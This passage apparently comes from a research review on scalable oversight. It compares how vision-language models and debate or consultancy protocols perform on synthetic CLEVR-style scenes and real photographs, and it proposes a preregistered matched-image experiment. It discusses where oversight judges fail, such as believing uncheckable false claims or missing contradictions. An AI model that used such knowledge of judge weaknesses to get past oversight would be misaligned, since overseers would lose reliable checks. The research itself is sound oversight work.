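Vellamcheti and colleagues ran one procedure on synthetic and real scenes, asking the same kind of question about unseen viewpoints in both. Their benchmark, CVT-Bench, has 100 CLEVR-style synthetic scenes with 5,703 questions and 100 real indoor scenes with 6,130. The real scenes come from 3DSSG, a collection of 3D room reconstructions with labelled objects, and two annotators checked the objects and relations by hand.

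The model receives the scene as a picture, a text list of the objects with *bounding boxes* (rectangles that mark where each object appears), or a "scene graph", which here means the same list plus the relations visible from the camera. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for prompts that contained a single scene. The averages are calculated from the five scores above them.

| Model | Picture: synthetic | Picture: real | Boxes: synthetic | Boxes: real | Scene graph: synthetic | Scene graph: real |
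|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 82.9 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 61.6 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 78.1 | 68.9 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 83.4 | 77.6 |

Absolute accuracy did not carry over. Every model did worse on the real scenes in every format, by 4.3 to 14.4 points.

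From the synthetic set to the real one, the average fell by 10.2 points with bounding boxes and 9.2 with pictures. The models that read boxes saw no pixels, so the look of the photographs can't explain their fall. A possible reason is that CLEVR objects come in only two sizes, so a small box usually means a distant object. In a real room, a small box could be a distant sofa or a nearby lamp. The fall was smaller, 5.8 points, when the text also stated the relations seen from the camera, which fits this explanation. The real set also includes questions about "above" and "below" that the synthetic set lacks. The models did better on these than on the horizontal relations, so the fall on the relations that both sets share is probably larger than the averages suggest.

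Human scores fell much less than the models' scores from synthetic to real scenes. Three annotators answered about 180 questions on each kind of scene and scored 84.9 on the synthetic scenes and 81.8 on the real ones, while the models' average on the same questions fell from 79.9 to 70.7. Most of the questions about real scenes were therefore answerable, although the annotators saw only three scenes of each kind.

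The ranking of models held at the top. With pictures, Gemini came first and GPT-5.2 second on both sets, while the other three reversed their order. A standard summary is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of things ranked and $d$ is how many places each one moves between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Here two of the five models move two places each, so $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. That looks poor, but the three models that changed places were within 2.3 points of each other on the synthetic scenes and 1.3 on the real ones, so chance could easily have reordered them.

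The ranking of formats is more relevant to oversight, since each format gives a judge a different kind of access to the input. On average, both text formats beat the picture on both sets. But bounding boxes were best on the synthetic scenes, and the scene graph was best on the real ones, for all five models. Choosing boxes based on the synthetic results would have led to scores 2.9 points lower on real rooms than choosing the scene graph. Replacing the picture with a scene graph also helped more on real scenes, where it raised scores by 8.7 points, than on synthetic ones, where it raised them by 5.2. For Gemini, the same change lowered the score by 4.6 points on the synthetic scenes and raised it by 2.4 on the real ones.

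The models made similar kinds of error on synthetic and real scenes. Quarter turns were harder than half turns on both. Averaged over all formats, the models gave exactly the right relations for 81.8% of half turns and 57.3% of quarter turns on the synthetic scenes, and for 52.5% and 37.5% on the real ones. Average F1 also fell by almost the same amount when a prompt contained 20 scenes (10 for GPT-5.2). It dropped 20.8 points on synthetic scenes and 19.8 on real ones, with overlapping margins of error.

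Among scenes where a model made at least one mistake, its answers contradicted each other in about 56% of the synthetic cases and 66% of the real ones. The models made more mistakes on the real scenes, which left more chances for a contradiction. A study on CLEVR scenes might therefore underestimate how often a judge who looks for contradictions would catch a faulty set of answers about a real room.

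CVT-Bench tests spatial reasoning without a judge, debaters or consultants. Its results suggest that debaters would describe real rooms less accurately than CLEVR scenes, but they don't show how a judge would respond to those descriptions.

### Other comparisons

A second comparison gives more reason to worry about rankings. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 788 puzzles made of geometric shapes and 603 made of everyday objects and scenes. Both sets have the same five types of puzzle, such as finding the odd one out, but the researchers didn't match individual puzzles across the sets. "Natural" describes what the pictures in the second set show, since an image model generated some of them.

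| Model | Abstract puzzles | Natural puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 78.2% |

The three newest models finished in the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on natural puzzles largely because of one type, rotated figures, on which it scored 35.1% while the other two scored at least 74%. Without that type, it would still come last, but by less than three points.

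Over all 21 models, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.81, which is high but still compatible with a complete reversal among the best three. Including both weak and strong models produces a high correlation because almost any test can separate the two groups. A study of oversight methods could also find a high correlation for this reason if it includes several poor methods.

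Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave one model, OpenAI's o3, a tool for cropping, zooming and rotating images and for running code. The tool raised its accuracy on all five types of puzzle in both sets. The average rose from 33.8% to 50.4% on abstract puzzles and from 55.8% to 82.7% on natural ones, which removed about a quarter of the errors in the abstract set and three fifths in the natural set. So the benefit found on abstract puzzles also appeared on natural ones, but it was larger. This is only an analogy for partial access, because o3 had the whole picture from the start and the tool also gave it extra computation.

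Synthetic images aren't always easier than real ones. In *When Seeing Is not Enough* (2025), a benchmark in which models must gather missing evidence to find a target image, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59 on real images and 0.30 on synthetic kitchens. The paper suggests this is because the synthetic images repeat the same layouts and differ only in subtle ways. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) used 50 street photographs and 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes. Agreement was slightly lower on the synthetic scenes, but the models ranked in the same order.

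*BYO-Eval* (2025) offers the most closely matched synthetic and real images. Models counted one to eight chess pieces in synthetic images and in real reproductions of them. Results on the two sets correlated strongly for most models, but only at 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B, one of the less capable ones. A high correlation means that a model tends to do worse on the same counts in both sets, but it can still be less accurate on one set throughout.

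For tables and charts, *Visual-TableQA* (2025) compared how models rank on its synthetic tables and on other benchmarks. The rankings agreed strongly with those on ReachQA and less well with those on the human-annotated ChartQA and MATH-Vision. The paper attributes the difference to how much each benchmark depends on recognition or reasoning, so the weaker agreement may not be due to the tables being synthetic. It also reports that training on the synthetic tables carried over to other benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding experiment for oversight, in which a judge would be trained on debates about CLEVR scenes and tested on debates about photographs.

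### Oversight on both kinds of image

No published study seems to have run the same oversight protocol on matched synthetic and natural images. Adhikari and Lapata's questions covered both, but they did not report separate results for each. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) had two expert models defend competing answers before a blind judge on six multilingual and multimodal tasks. They report that this consistently beat using a single expert. Because the tasks differ in language, subject and format, they can show that a method works widely, but they can't isolate the effect of the image source.

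*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* comes closest to a comparison across image types. With a frozen judge, debate outperformed consultancy on digits, clothes and small photographs, but the margin varied widely. None of those datasets contains rendered scenes.

### A test that would settle it

An experimenter could start with 1,000 photographs and one question about each, written as a functional program. For every photograph, a generator would then produce a CLEVR-style scene on which the same chain of operations runs. Here are two matching programs, for "What colour is the mug left of the kettle?" and "What colour is the cylinder left of the cube?":

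```
query_color(unique(filter_name(mug,
    relate(left, unique(filter_name(kettle, scene()))))))

query_color(unique(filter_shape(cylinder,
    relate(left, unique(filter_shape(cube, scene()))))))
```

The scenes in each pair should have the same number of listed objects, the same correct answer and the same wrong alternative. GQA already supplies programs for photographs, but its scene graphs may omit objects, so two people would have to check every fact that a question depends on. For the mug question, they would confirm that there is one kettle with exactly one mug to its left, and check that mug's colour. They wouldn't need to list objects that don't affect the answer, such as spoons.

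A third set, using the same programs on rendered kitchens with mugs and kettles, would make the results easier to interpret. The kitchens have scene graphs as exact as CLEVR's, but they contain objects the judge knows something about. If the results differ between the blocks and the rendered kitchens, the cause is probably vocabulary or background knowledge. If they differ between the rendered kitchens and the photographs, the more likely causes are real clutter, ambiguity and errors in the answer key.

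The debaters, judges and instructions would be the same throughout. A coin flip would decide who defends the correct answer, because models that chose for themselves would probably be right more often on one set than on another. Assigning answers only partly solves this problem, because the debater assigned the correct answer may still misread a photograph. The experimenter should also ask each debater for the decisive fact outside the debate and report how often each answers correctly.

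Ranking only three or four methods would show very little, because two unrelated rankings of four methods agree perfectly one time in 24. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) provides ten. In one, the judge decides alone, and in another it hears one side and can't ask questions. The other eight are four versions of consultancy and four of debate, each with two or four rounds. In consultancy, either the consultant or the judge goes first, and in debate, the debaters speak together or in turn. The paper calls for tests on more datasets. To measure the effect of access, the experimenter could rerun one version of consultancy and one of debate with two verified facts. Running these twelve conditions on three sets of 1,000 questions would produce 36,000 verdicts for each judge. The experiment should include at least two text-only judges of different sizes, because a ranking might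 hold for one and not the other.

Elasky and colleagues compare protocols with a *paired bootstrap*, which also suits this test. A computer draws 1,000 matched questions at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the verdicts on each question together. It recalculates every method's accuracy and the rank correlation between the image sets, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because some protocols, especially consultancy, make a judge more inclined to agree. Accuracy is adequate here because the coin flip keeps a judge from gaining by agreeing more often.

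Chance lowers the rank correlation between image sets even if changing the images has no effect, because methods with almost equal accuracy swap places at random. The experimenter can measure this by splitting the questions about the CLEVR-style scenes in half and correlating the methods' rankings on the two halves. If that correlation is only 0.7, then a correlation of 0.7 between half of the CLEVR-style questions and half of the photograph questions is not evidence that the ranking fails to transfer.

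The rank correlation can be high even when the best method on synthetic scenes is not the best on photographs. If the top three of ten methods reverse their order and the rest keep their ranks, the correlation is still $1 - 48/990 = 0.95$. So the experimenter should also report how much accuracy someone would lose on photographs by using the method that won on CLEVR-style scenes. The experimenter should use half of the photographs to pick the best method for photographs and the other half to score the methods, because picking and scoring on the same photographs would tend to exaggerate the loss.

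The criteria for failure have to be public before the first debate. The thresholds below are one reasonable choice:

| What might carry over | Failure |
|---|---|
| Absolute accuracy | The accuracy of debate differs by more than 5 points between CLEVR-style scenes and photographs |
| Ranking of methods | The rank correlation is below 0.6, or the winner on CLEVR-style scenes is more than 3 points below the best method on photographs |
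| Kind of error | The most common cause of wrong verdicts is different |
| Effect of more access | Two verified facts add less than half as much on photographs |

For the numerical criteria, a result counts as a failure only if the whole 95% interval is beyond the threshold, and as a success only if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the question stays open. If, on 20% of questions, only one of two methods leads to the right verdict, 1,000 questions are enough to estimate the gap between the methods to within about 2.8 points, and the change in that gap from one image set to another to within about four. That would be enough to detect the fall in debate's lead over consultancy from 12 points to 5 in the invented table, but confirming a four-point loss from choosing the wrong method would take several thousand photographs.

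People would have to read the debates to identify the kind of error. They could sort 200 wrong verdicts from each image set by cause: the judge believed a false claim it could not check, missed a contradiction in the text, or rejected a true claim because it seemed unlikely. With 200 verdicts, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. Rejected true claims deserve particular attention because CLEVR's random colours give a judge almost no reason to make that mistake, so a method that looks safe on CLEVR could still fail on photographs of objects in unexpected colours, such as a green banana.
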